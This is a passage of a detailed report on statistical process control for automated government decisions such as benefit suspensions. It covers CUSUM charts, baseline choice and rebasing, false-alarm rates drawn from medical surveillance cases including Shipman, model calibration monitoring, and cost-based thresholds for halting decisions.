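After two years the agency suspends 1,280 people a week instead of 800, and has made about 25,000 more suspensions than it would have at the old rate. The rise alone never triggers an alarm. Chance would push a single week's count over the moving limit about once in two years, but the next week's count would probably be back under it, and an official could easily dismiss the alarm.

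The average reaches the fixed limit after nine months. The alarm would usually come sooner, after about five months on average, because random variation would push a single week over the limit before the average reaches it. The CUSUM with a fixed reference value of 820 suspensions would signal after about four months.

A sudden fault can also raise a moving baseline and hide the next fault. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) uses a baseline of the previous seven weeks to monitor German cases of Salmonella Newport. The method detected a known outbreak in 2011, but the outbreak weeks then entered the baseline and raised the limit so far that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak straight afterwards.

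The revised Farrington algorithm guards against this by excluding the latest 26 weeks from the baseline. If the example agency did the same with its 13-week average, the gap would grow from 0.16 to about 0.76 points, and roughly one week in three would trigger a signal. The baseline still adapts to lasting changes, but it does so half a year later.

Always fitting a trend, as Noufaily and colleagues recommend for the revised algorithm, would also be dangerous here. Once the suspension rate had risen steadily for long enough, the fitted trend would predict further rises, and a worsening file would look normal. They recommend it because otherwise the results can jump from one week to the next as the trend goes in and out of the model, which is sensible for a disease that has been spreading for years. Allévius and Höhle explain that the original algorithm is more restrictive, including a trend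 only if the trend is statistically significant, the data cover at least three years, and the prediction stays below the highest past count. For adverse actions, an agency should probably leave the trend out unless somebody can explain what causes it.

The same problem occurs in machine learning, where researchers look for "concept drift", a change in the data that makes a model less accurate. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, note that methods for detecting it most often use the average of all data to date as the expected value. If the example agency began averaging when the rise began, its baseline would rise half as fast as the rate. The gap between the two would take 18 months to reach 0.9 points, and the rate would then be 5.8%.

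### Too little data, or bad data

A fixed baseline has to be right to begin with. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* asks for at least 20 points before anyone calculates limits, and Safer Care Victoria (2024) asks for 30. Allévius and Höhle give a formula that shows the difference this makes. If the data follow a normal curve and the analyst sets the upper limit three estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean, an ordinary week will exceed it this often, on average over all the baselines that chance could produce:

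| Weeks in the baseline | Chance that an ordinary week exceeds the upper limit | About once every |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.55% | 65 weeks |
| 20 | 0.43% | 230 weeks |
| 25 | 0.36% | 280 weeks |
| 30 | 0.31% | 320 weeks |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 0.135% | 740 weeks |

Going from seven weeks to 20 helps a lot, while going from 20 to 30 helps much less.

A CUSUM is more sensitive to a wrong baseline than a three-sigma chart, because it adds the same small error to its total every week. With 25 weeks of data, the example agency's estimate of its average will typically be off by about 12 suspensions. If the true average is 812 and the agency believes it is 800, upward false alarms would go from about once in 740 weeks to once in 390 on the three-sigma chart, and from about once in 720 weeks to once in 130 on the CUSUM.

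More data does not help if the fault was present from the start of the baseline. NHS Education for Scotland advises freezing a baseline only when it contains no special causes, meaning signals that something has changed. A rule that was wrong throughout the baseline produces no such signals, and it creates no unusually high weeks for other methods to discount. Before adopting a baseline, the agency should therefore have people re-examine a random sample of the suspensions in it and repair any serious fault they find.

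Self-starting charts begin after a few points instead of waiting for a full baseline, and they add each new point to the baseline unless it signals. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* warns that they need strict assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the early estimates. Early faults are especially hard to detect because they can become part of the baseline. Suppose the example agency has four normal weeks, then a fault raises the rate by 0.6 points. After 12 faulty weeks, three-quarters of the baseline is faulty, and the rate is only 0.15 points above the baseline average. If the chart hasn't signalled by then, it probably won't. The guide passes on advice to analyse the whole record again once there is enough data, which would give the agency another chance to notice that the first four weeks were different.

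Some charts start even sooner by using prior information. Apsemidis, Weyermair and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Region-Specific SARS-CoV-2 Data for Statistical Wastewater Monitoring*, worked with virus measurements from 48 Austrian treatment plants. The data had no clear normal period, so they chose by eye a stretch of summer 2023 when levels were lowest. They then tried a chart that combines new data with prior expectations. With two days of data and the preceding five weeks as the prior, the chart flagged the third day as abnormal. This is weak evidence because they had chosen the period for its low levels, so a rise was almost bound to follow. They also caution that with two data points the result depends mainly on the prior.

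### Starting without a history

A new system has no past rate, so its first expected value has to come from a pilot, a forecast or an absolute standard.

A pilot is usually small, so the control limits should include the uncertainty in its rate. If the example agency had tried its software on 2,000 cases and suspended 80, the pilot rate would be 4% with a standard error of 0.44 points. Combining this with the ordinary weekly variation of 0.3 points gives limits of about 2.4% and 5.6%, compared with 3.1% and 4.9% from the weekly variation alone.

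The agency can make a forecast by running last year's cases through the new software. This gives it far more than 2,000 cases, although they all date from last year. It should write the forecast down before launch, because people who already know the result can usually find a reason they expected it. If the forecast is 4% and the rate in the first live week is 7%, somebody should find out why before the second week's suspensions go out.

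Neither method tests whether the suspensions are right. A pilot may have been wrong from the start, and a rerun of old cases repeats any mistake in the rules. Checking files against an absolute standard does test this, and the standard cannot drift. If the agency accepts an error rate of at most 5% and reviews 100 suspensions a week, it can use the earlier three-sigma threshold of 12 errors. The agency could use the forecast for roughly its first six months, then replace it with its own baseline, but it should keep the absolute standard permanently.

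### Models that learn from past cases

Some systems contain a learned model, which estimates a probability from patterns in past cases instead of following written conditions. Suppose the example agency's software estimates the probability that a claimant has been overpaid and suspends everyone who scores 80% or more. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models deteriorate, separates several kinds of change, two of which matter most here.

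In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the link between inputs and outcomes does not. For example, if more claimants take casual work, more of them get high scores and suspensions rise, but each score is still as reliable as before. Adjusting for case mix handles this kind of shift fairly well.

In a concept shift, the link between a person's record and the outcome being predicted changes. Suppose a new law lets claimants keep their earnings from short jobs, and this halves the odds that a person with a given record has been overpaid. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, but the true odds are now 2 to 1, or 67%. The model still gives the same people the same scores, so the agency suspends as many people as before. Among people who score 80%, wrong suspensions rise from 20 in 100 to 33 in 100. Neither a chart of the suspension rate nor a comparison of this month's scores with last year's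 would show this increase.

The model's calibration has failed here, meaning that its probabilities no longer match how often the events happen. A model can lose calibration and still rank people correctly. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury, in which the ranking stayed stable over nine years while the calibration got worse. Loss of calibration matters for any system with a fixed cut-off, because the cut-off relies on the probabilities being accurate.

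### A CUSUM for calibration

Franck and colleagues designed a CUSUM chart to detect this kind of failure. It needs only the model's predictions and the outcomes, so an agency could use it on software whose workings the supplier keeps secret. The chart tests whether the true probability is still p, as the model predicts, or has become

g(p) = δp<sup>γ</sup> / (δp<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>γ</sup>)

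Here δ multiplies the odds, and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. If both are 1, g(p) = p and the model is calibrated. The analyst chooses the values that would be important to detect. For the example agency, these could be δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, which would halve the odds.

Each reviewed case then adds a weight to the total, as in the CUSUM of Steiner and colleagues, which is the special case with γ = 1. For a person who scored 80%, the alternative probability is 67%. The total rises by ln(0.333/0.2) = 0.51 if the reviewer finds that the person had not been overpaid, and falls by 0.18 otherwise.

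The control limit changes over time because the mix of predictions changes. At each step, a computer simulates several thousand possible outcomes, assuming the model is right, and sets the limit so that only a small, chosen share of the simulated totals exceed it. This keeps the chance of a false alarm about the same at every step.

In simulations with a false-alarm chance of 1 in 200, the chart gave a false alarm every 205 to 234 periods on average when predictions were calibrated. When the researchers doubled or halved δ or γ, the chart took an average of 28 to 43 periods to signal with one prediction per period, and 16 to 20 with three. They always tuned the chart to the change they had made, which makes it look more effective than it would be if the change were not known in advance.

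The researchers also tried the chart on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs of vehicles and animals. A neural network, a model that learns from examples, estimated the probability that each picture showed a vehicle. Its raw scores were badly overconfident. On the correction curve the researchers fitted, a score of 99% corresponded to a probability of about 66%. They used 2,500 test pictures to correct the scores and monitored the other 7,500, and the chart did not signal.

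In a second trial, the researchers kept birds and aeroplanes out of both the training and the correction. The first 3,500 monitored pictures contained none, and the chart did not signal. From picture 3,501, about half were birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled at picture 3,533. The chance of a false alarm was 1 in 100,000 at each step, so the signal is unlikely to be due to luck. Only two of the four versions of the chart, which were set to look for different changes, detected the problem, so an agency would probably need several.

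The test was easy in some respects. The new pictures arrived all at once and in large numbers, and Franck and colleagues say detection may take longer if new types appear only occasionally. Each picture also came with the right answer, which an agency would have to get from reviewers or appeals. An agency that reviews only suspended cases learns about calibration only at scores of 80% and above.

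### Honest rebasing

Franck and colleagues advise against responding to a signal on the calibration chart by simply correcting the model's probabilities with recent data, because it is important to understand why the predictions stopped matching events. Their advice applies equally to rebasing an ordinary chart.

NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) bases the decision to recalculate limits on three questions. Has the process shifted by more than chance would explain? Can you identify a real change that caused the shift? Has the shift lasted for enough data points? If any answer is no, you keep the old limits.

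The guide illustrates the risks with a die that was rolled 15 times, then 12 more times with 20 added to each score, and then replaced by a special die that gave scores of 14 to 16. An analyst who never recalculated would have missed the final fall, because 15 is still far above the scores from the first 15 rolls. Recalculating after only four of the higher scores produced signals at rolls 22, 25 and 27, although nothing about the die had changed.

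When a hospital rebases a chart, the reason is often an improvement that staff want to maintain. An agency monitoring adverse actions may instead rebase because someone wants to stop the alerts about a deterioration. iSixSigma advises repairing a degraded process and keeping the existing limits if repair is possible, and recalculating them if the change is permanent. That is reasonable for a machine, but a manager could call almost any faulty rule permanent if it were expensive enough to repair, so the agency needs stricter conditions for rebasing.

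An agency should write down the reason for a new baseline before recalculating anything. The note should name the law, release or file that changed, the date, and the expected change in the rate, estimated by rerunning old cases. "The rate has been higher lately" only describes the signal. Software can make this step too easy to skip. *Rebaselining Control Limits*, AUS-DOH-Safety-and-Quality's instructions for a charting tool, offers two methods. Users can click on a point to recalculate everything after it, or add a column to the data that marks each baseline period. Clicking is meant for exploring data. The column is better for official charts because it leaves a record.

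The old baseline should stay on the chart as a line across the new period. The drifting agency's chart would then show 6.4% beside the original 4% after two years, however many times officials had rebased it.

Someone other than the system's manager should approve the change, since the manager looks better with a higher baseline. That person should also see a fresh sample of reviewed files. If the share of wrong suspensions is above the absolute standard, the agency should not rebase, even if the written reason is true.

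There is a reasonable case for rebasing often, because old limits give false alarms after every harmless change and people learn to ignore the alarms. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* recommends regularly checking whether the baseline still fits, using recent data that did not signal, but acknowledges that it is not always clear how often to check or which data to include in an update. If a fault develops slowly, most recent weeks will not have signalled, so their data would enter the new baseline.

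If the agency with the drifting rate rebased every quarter on its latest 13 weeks, the rate would never get more than about 0.44 points above the baseline, and the chart would give one or two isolated signals a year. Each rebasing would also base the new baseline on only 13 weeks of data and erase whatever the CUSUM had accumulated. The agency would do better to adjust the expected value for causes it can measure, such as the season and the mix of claimants, and to rebase only for changes it can name and date.

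## False alarms: how often they come and what they cost

Even an agency with a sound baseline will get false alarms, which are signals that occur when the process has not changed. A three-sigma chart updated weekly gives one about every seven years. But an agency that splits its suspensions by rule, region and channel could easily run 200 such charts, and at least one of them will signal by chance in about two weeks out of five.

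### How many alarms are real

Each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm in any week, so with 200 charts the agency should expect about 28 false alarms a year (200 × 52 × 0.0027). If two real faults occur each year and the charts catch 90% of them, real faults account for 1.8 of about 30 alarms, or 6%. Half of the false alarms are on the low side, so an agency that investigates only rises would have 14 false alarms a year, and 11% of its alarms would be real.

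Running fewer charts or widening the limits reduces false alarms, but either change can cause the charts to miss real faults. In this table, each fault raises the rate on one rule's chart by 2.5 standard deviations, and complaints expose it after six weeks if no chart has signalled by then.

| Charts | Limits, in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Faults caught within six weeks, out of two a year | Share of alarms that are real |
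|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 28 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 51% |
| The 50 riskiest rules | 3 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 20, each combining ten rules | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 5% |

With limits at four standard deviations, about half the alarms are real, but the charts miss two-thirds of faults. Keeping only the charts for the riskiest rules works better, provided the agency can tell in advance where faults will occur. Combining rules into one chart helps little, because a fault in one of ten equal rules barely changes the combined rate.

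These figures also assume that the limits are correct. If the estimated standard deviation were a fifth too small on every chart, the agency would get about 170 false alarms a year instead of 28. The only solution Woodall saw to the problem of running many charts at once was to widen the limits, but statisticians have since proposed several others.

### Signals with a harmless cause

Many alarms that uncover no fault still correctly signal a change in the process, as when Parliament lowers the earnings limit and the suspension rate rises from 4% to 6%. The remedy is planned rebasing. Wider limits would not help, because a rise of two percentage points is nearly seven standard deviations for the example agency, and the rate would cross even a five-sigma limit in most weeks.

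Other changes are real but too small to matter. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether a medical model's performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, instead of whether it has fallen at all. An agency could test whether its rate of wrong suspensions has risen more than one percentage point above the usual 5%.

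It helps to record whether each closed alarm came from chance, a harmless change or a fault. Many chance alarms suggest that the limits are too narrow, while many harmless changes suggest that the expected value leaves something out. The records will be imperfect, since an investigator who finds no cause can't be certain that there wasn't one.

### What an alarm costs

If staff re-examine 100 files after each alarm and each file takes half an hour, 28 false alarms a year take up 1,400 hours, which is most of one official's working year.

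A false alarm does more harm if the agency halts decisions in response. Suppose a false alarm on the example agency's overall chart stops all suspensions for two weeks. The agency holds back 1,600 suspensions, and at the usual 5% error rate about 1,520 of them are right. The people in those cases keep receiving money they aren't entitled to, for an extra week on average, and may have to pay it back. For the other 80 people, the delay gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake.

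After the halt, the held suspensions have to go out alongside the new ones. If the phone lines and reviewers can handle 1,000 suspensions a week, only 200 can come from the backlog, so clearing it takes another eight weeks. A thousand a week is also above the chart's upper limit of 980, so the restart would trigger alarms. The agency can avoid this by plotting suspensions by the week the software proposed them.

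Staff who investigate one false alarm after another may also stop taking alarms seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. The 200 three-sigma charts give about 16 false alarms for every real one. If staff looked closely at only a third of the alarms, picked more or less at random, they would find about 0.6 faults a year. The four-sigma charts catch 0.7 faults a year and raise only one or two alarms.

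### Shipman and Bristol in hindsight

The closest field evidence comes from medicine, and much of it follows two British scandals. In 2000, a court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 patients, and he may have killed more than 200 others. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery.

*Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, Lancet, 2001) applied Shewhart's charts retrospectively to six cases, including these two. The researchers plotted the charts on graph paper with square-root scales, designed for counts of successes and failures. They argued that such charts should have a central role in overseeing the quality of medical care.

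The timing of a possible alarm is less certain. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used a method that the statistician Abraham Wald had published in 1947. Much like a CUSUM, it adds up evidence case by case, until the total crosses either an upper boundary, which indicates a problem, or a lower one, which indicates no problem. They tested for a doubling of the odds of death. With boundaries they considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of a national register of heart surgery in 1991. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors he was compared with. The same test raised no alarm for a team of London heart surgeons.

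Both studies examined people who had already been singled out. Anyone monitoring every doctor in the country would have had thousands of charts without knowing in advance which doctors to look at.

### Thirty-three family doctors

*Following Shipman* (2003), by Aylin, Best and colleagues, reports a test of CUSUM charts on deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. The researchers widened the limits to allow for overdispersion. When they set the charts to detect a rise of two standard deviations, the charts flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman. At four standard deviations, they flagged Shipman and 11 others.

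The researchers calculated a false-alarm rate of 5% at the lower setting. Woodall describes this as the share of all alarms that are false. Woodall also warns that the calculation assumes the analyst knows how many doctors have abnormal death rates at the start, and that all these rates are too high by the same amount. By that definition, chance would explain only one or two of the 33 alarms. The researchers thought that poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the rest. The calculated rate was therefore a poor guide to how often an investigator would find anything wrong.

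*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up the five of the 11 doctors who worked in West Sussex. In the year each doctor's chart crossed the alarm level, the doctor's patients died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the local rate, even after detailed adjustment for age and sex. The five doctors' patients had 257 deaths in total, about 110 more than expected, so the alarms were not due to chance.

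More than a third of the deaths had occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest share of such deaths generally had the highest death rates. Two experienced family doctors read the notes of 153 patients. In 39 cases neither was sure they would have signed the death certificate, but this turned out to be because the records lacked detail. They found no evidence of malpractice or negligence.

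Billett and colleagues concluded that the doctors probably had unusually many nursing-home patients. Other investigations of doctors flagged by the Shipman Inquiry found the same pattern. The conclusion is plausible but not certain, because the reviewers knew which doctors they were checking and had no comparison group. The investigators also noted that nursing-home care can be poor, so the explanation might hide a problem. The work cost several thousand pounds.

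### Alerts to English hospitals

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have sent alerts to English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Their CUSUM charts compare deaths for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures with the number expected from patients' risks. With about 135 trusts, there are about 16,500 charts.

Cecil, Bottle and colleagues explain in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (2018) that the system's designers prioritised suppressing false alarms because large numbers of them would erode confidence in the system. The designers set each chart's chance of a false alarm at 0.1% a year, which gives about 17 false alarms a year across all the charts. Weekly three-sigma charts of the same groups would give about 2,300.

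Between January 2011 and November 2013 the system generated 255 alerts. The researchers calculated that chance could account for up to 49 of them, or 19%. They said the true number might be higher, because some trusts may always have higher death rates than the risk model predicts, and ordinary variation would push those trusts over the limit more often.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) traced what followed 204 alerts from this period. The hospital regulator asked trusts to investigate 154 of them. The trusts found care they could improve in 106 of these cases (69%), and in 38 (25%) they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. In 22 cases the only problem was how staff had coded the records, and in 17 the trust found nothing to improve.

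Nobody did the same reviews at hospitals that had received no alert, so the 69% is hard to interpret. Reviewers who look for problems usually find some, and an earlier study found avoidable deaths in every hospital it sampled. The investigations were also slow and laborious. The letter went out a median of 15 weeks after a chart crossed its limit, and the regulator then kept the case open for a median of 23 weeks. Staff read 3,856 sets of patient notes.

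The same study has the closest thing here to evidence of alarm fatigue. The regulator pursued 11 of the 25 alerts that followed another for the same trust and condition within 12 months, compared with 143 of the 179 others. But it seldom recorded why it closed a case, and it may have sensibly avoided investigating the same problem twice. Trusts with repeated alerts were also less likely to report problems in the care they provided.

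Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death, relative to what the model expected, fell by 61% within nine months of an alert, but much of the fall came before the letters could have had any effect. Trusts averaged 3.77 deaths a month in the group concerned in the three months up to the alert, and 2.49 in the next three months, when most had yet to receive the letter. Some hospitals may have been watching their own figures. But alerts follow unusually bad periods, and the period after that is usually better even if nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean. An agency that changes a rule after a false alarm will similarly see the rate fall, and may wrongly conclude that it has fixed a fault.

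*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, a smaller test, re-examined 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, using Wald's method to look for a doubling of the odds of death. The researchers set the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of missing a real rise at 10%. In 83 hospital-years the system gave six alerts at three hospitals. The state's public reports identified five at two hospitals, so at least one alert had no counterpart in the reports.

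### What carries over to benefits

False alarms would also add up for a benefits agency with hundreds of charts, and it should expect many alarms to come from differences between groups that its expected values don't account for, as with the nursing-home patients. But the agency could investigate much faster by rerunning cases on the previous version of the software instead of reading notes for months.

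The share of alarms that are real does not carry over from medicine to administrative decisions, because it depends on how often faults occur. Murderous doctors are extremely rare, whereas an agency may change its software every month, and any change can introduce a fault. A count of deaths is also undisputed, but a suspension may be right or wrong. A hospital alert doesn't stop the hospital's work, so this evidence can't show the consequences of a halt.

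### Fixing the chance of a false alarm per year

A chart with an average run length of 370 weeks gives a false alarm about once every seven years on average, but it has a 13% chance of giving one in its first year. The Bavarian hospital study, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, therefore set its CUSUM limits by choosing the chance of a false alarm in a year. A computer simulates many thousands of years at a hospital that is performing normally and records the highest CUSUM total in each. If the chosen chance is 5%, the limit is the total that only 5% of the simulated years exceed.

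At this setting, 34 of 261 charts signalled on real data. If every hospital were performing normally, chance would produce about 13 signals, so more than a third of the alarms could be false. The method also missed many simulated deteriorations, especially at small hospitals. A hospital with seven patients a year and a normal failure rate of 1.25% has an 84% chance of a year with no failures, even after the odds of failure double. Large hospitals get higher limits, and one stayed within its limit even though a third of its hip-fracture patients waited more than 24 hours for surgery.

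For the example agency's CUSUM of 100 reviewed files a week, stricter limits reduce false alarms much more than they delay detection. With h = 5, the chance of a false alarm in a year is about 20%. Raising h by one error roughly doubles the average time between false alarms, but adds only about a third of a week to the time needed to detect a doubling of the error rate. An h of about 7 would lower the yearly chance to 5% and raise the average detection delay from 2.6 weeks to 3.3. An h of about 12 would lower the chance to 0.1%, the level used for English hospitals, and raise the delay to 5.2 weeks. At that setting, about 100 more people would wrongly lose payments before the signal than with h = 5.

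### One scale for every chart

An agency can compare charts of different measures by converting each week's result into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. Three-sigma limits correspond to a p-value of 0.0027. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, study charts that signal whenever the p-value is at or below a chosen level, α. If each week's p-value is valid whatever happened in earlier weeks, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/α weeks, or about 370 weeks when α is 0.0027.

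They also prove a weaker guarantee for weeks that resemble one another in unknown ways. The chance of a false alarm by week m can't be more than mα, because it can't exceed the sum of the weekly chances. It follows that the average run length is at least

1/(2α) + 1/2

which is about 186 weeks for α = 0.0027. To guarantee 370 weeks, the agency would have to halve α, which moves the limits from 3 to 3.2 standard deviations. The fault of 2.5 standard deviations would then take an average of 4.2 weeks to detect instead of 3.2. The guarantee doesn't protect against a wrong baseline, because the p-values would be wrong as well.

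Smoothing p-values can delay detection far more. Nguyen and Wang show that an ordinary weighted average of p-values is not a valid p-value, and in the simplest case the analyst has to double it to get one. In normal weeks p-values average about 0.5. With a weight of 20% on the latest week, the doubled average would take 27 weeks to fall to 0.0027, even if every p-value after the fault were zero. Nguyen and Wang also describe averages that react sooner because they give small p-values more influence.

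### False discoveries across 200 charts

An agency can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of limiting false alarms on each chart. The best-known method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the week's p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 charts and a target of 10%, the agency compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/200 = 0.0005, the next with 0.1 × 2/200 = 0.001, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and investigates that chart and every chart with a smaller p-value.

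If the agency looks only for rises, a fault on a single chart must reach 3.3 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. A corrupt file that affects ten charts at once needs to reach only about 2.6 on each, so the method suits faults that spread across several rules or regions. A fault of 2.5 standard deviations on one chart takes about 4.7 weeks to detect.

The 10% target applies to each week separately, so the method allows false alarms in 10% of weeks without a fault, or about five weeks a year. The agency would catch only about 1.5 real faults a year within six weeks, so in roughly three-quarters of the weeks with alarms, the alarms would be false.

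For systems with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues point to methods such as SAFFRON, which control the false discovery rate over time as well. Each test uses up part of SAFFRON's allowance for error, and each discovery restores some of it. When faults are rare, the allowance has to last a long time. If the agency spread an allowance of 10% evenly over the 5,200 tests in half a year, the limit would be about 4.1 standard deviations, and the same fault would take about 19 weeks to detect. SAFFRON uses its allowance more efficiently than this, but still has difficulty detecting rare faults.

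There is little practical experience with such methods. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the American medical regulator, had any plan for monitoring after release.

### Checking as often as you like

Researchers running clinical trials face a related problem, because they want to stop a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. The James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* explains that the usual formulas for error probabilities apply to a single analysis and fail when researchers repeatedly analyse accumulating data. Testing at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of a false positive after five analyses and 32% after fifty.

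Some tests remain valid no matter how often the agency checks the results. For the reviewed files, the agency can start with 1, double it for each wrong suspension and multiply it by 0.947 for each correct one. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios used in the CUSUM. At the normal error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, the running result then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, even if the agency checks it after every file for decades.

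The result of a single sequential test shrinks while decisions are normal. After one good year it would be so small that, if the error rate then doubled, it would take about 44 weeks to reach 100. Woodall considers such a test unsuitable for monitoring for this reason, and notes that restarting it repeatedly makes an eventual false alarm certain.

Restarting works if each new test gets a smaller share of the 1%. The agency could give half to the test starting in week 1, a sixth to the one starting in week 2, a twelfth to the one starting in week 3, and in general 1/(s(s + 1)) to the one starting in week s. These shares never add up to more than the full 1%. A fault that begins after one normal year would take about six weeks to detect, and one that begins after ten normal years about eight.

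The CUSUM with a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm detects the same fault in about five weeks. Its total chance of a false alarm would reach 1% after ten years, and few benefit systems run that long without major changes, so an agency with one such chart would gain little from the lifetime guarantee.

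## Setting the level that halts decisions automatically

Agencies have halted automated decisions under outside pressure. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recounts that the UK Home Office suspended a system for visa applications after critics accused it of "entrenched racism" because it treated nationality as a risk factor. HMRC stopped opening Child Benefit enquiries only after claimants, newspapers and Members of Parliament had complained.

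Decisions would halt automatically when a charted measure reaches a level that officials chose in advance. There seems to be no published case of an agency doing this for adverse actions, so the results for the example agency are calculated rather than observed.

### Statistical limits, absolute standards and ceilings

An agency can halt decisions when a chart crosses its statistical limit, or when reviewers find more wrong decisions than an absolute standard allows. It can also set a volume ceiling on adverse actions, such as 1,000 suspensions a week. A volume ceiling requires neither past data nor reviewers.

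Suppose the example agency uses all three. The statistical limit is the CUSUM of 100 reviewed files a week, with the normal rate taken from the system's past. For the absolute standard, the agency decides to stop suspending people if more than 10% of suspensions are wrong. Ten errors in 100 files would be poor evidence that the true rate is above 10%, so the agency halts the system at 18 errors, which a system with a rate of exactly 10% would reach about one week in 100. The ceiling is 1,000 suspensions, the most that the agency's phone lines and reviewers can handle.

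| What goes wrong | Statistical limit | Absolute standard | Volume ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong suspensions doubles from 5% to 10% | Halt after about three weeks | Rarely halts | No halt |
| 30% of suspensions wrong since launch | Rarely halts | Halt in the first week | No halt |
| Suspensions rise tenfold, with 5% still wrong | No halt | No halt | Halt in the first week |

The tenfold rise, like the earlier crackdown, leaves the error rate unchanged, so only the ceiling stops it. The ceiling forces somebody to make a decision before the system affects far more people, but it doesn't test whether any suspension is right.

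The absolute standard is slow to trigger a halt when the error rate is only a little too high. If 15% of suspensions were wrong, the agency would wait about four weeks on average for a week with 18 errors. The agency could halt decisions at a lower count, but then it would sometimes stop a system that meets the standard.

### The cost of a needless halt

In 1956 the statistician A. J. Duncan proposed choosing the design of a factory's control chart by its total cost. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, showed how to find the exact minimum in Duncan's model, and how much the cost rises if the design is somewhat off. The model covers the sample size, the time between samples and the width of the limits. If the first two are already fixed, a simpler version is enough:

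weekly cost = H/A + f × D × w

Here H is the cost of one needless halt, A is the average number of weeks between false alarms, f is the number of faults per week, D is the detection delay in weeks, and w is the number of extra wrong decisions each week while a fault lasts. Raising the trigger level (h on the CUSUM chart) increases both A and D.

The agency can measure all harm in wrong suspensions, which avoids putting a money value on them. Suppose it has one fault a year (f = 1/52), and each fault doubles the error rate, adding 40 wrong suspensions a week. The needless two-week halt described earlier delays about 1,520 correct suspensions by an average of one week. If officials think delaying eight correct suspensions by a week is about as bad as one wrong suspension, H is roughly 200. The table also gives results for an H of 20.

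| Trigger level (errors) | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detection | Weekly cost if H = 200 | Weekly cost if H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 116 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 236 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 480 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 2,100 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

With H at 200, the best level is 6. Needless halts then account for about 0.4 wrong suspensions a week and slow detection for 2.3, or about 140 a year in total. With H at 20, the best level is 3, by a small margin.

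Using Siegmund's rough formula for run lengths would have led to a choice of level 5. The formula gives costs of 3.7, 2.3 and 2.8 at levels 3, 5 and 8, because it overestimates the time between false alarms. The error matters little here, since the cost at every level from 5 to 8 is within a tenth of the minimum. A level of 3 nearly doubles the cost.

The fault rate, f, is probably the hardest number to know. It matters as much as H, because multiplying f by twelve has the same effect on the best level as dividing H by twelve. An agency that introduces a fault with every monthly release should therefore halt at about level 3, even if it considers a needless halt as bad as 200 wrong suspensions.

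Necessary halts, like unnecessary ones, hold back correct suspensions. The rule leaves this out because each fault leads to one necessary halt whatever the level, so counting these halts would not change the choice of level.

### Can these harms be priced?

Many people would object to the whole calculation. One person may lose their home because of a wrong suspension, while another may only have to make a few anxious phone calls, and it seems wrong to weigh either harm against an agency's convenience.

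Any trigger level implies a judgement about how many wrong suspensions are as bad as one needless halt, whether or not officials write it down. Under the assumptions above, level 5 is the best choice only if a needless halt is as bad as about 60 to 120 wrong suspensions. A level of about 12, which would match the false-alarm rate chosen for English hospitals, implies a figure of something like 10,000, which few officials would defend if they saw it.

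H also doesn't have to be precise. Each tenfold increase in H raises the best level by only about three errors, so if officials disagree about H by a factor of ten, their choices differ by one week of detection delay. That week still matters, because 40 people would wrongly lose a payment in it.

The objection is stronger against the use of averages. Counting wrong suspensions gives the same weight to suspending a terminally ill person as to suspending a student with savings, and the agency could in principle accept very bad outcomes for a few people if they were rare enough. The cost rule should therefore not apply to events that ought never to happen, such as a suspension under a withdrawn rule, where a single case should halt decisions under that rule. The cost rule also should not be able to relax the absolute standard. Within those limits, using the cost rule seems better than choosing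 a level by intuition.

### Investigate, slow down, halt

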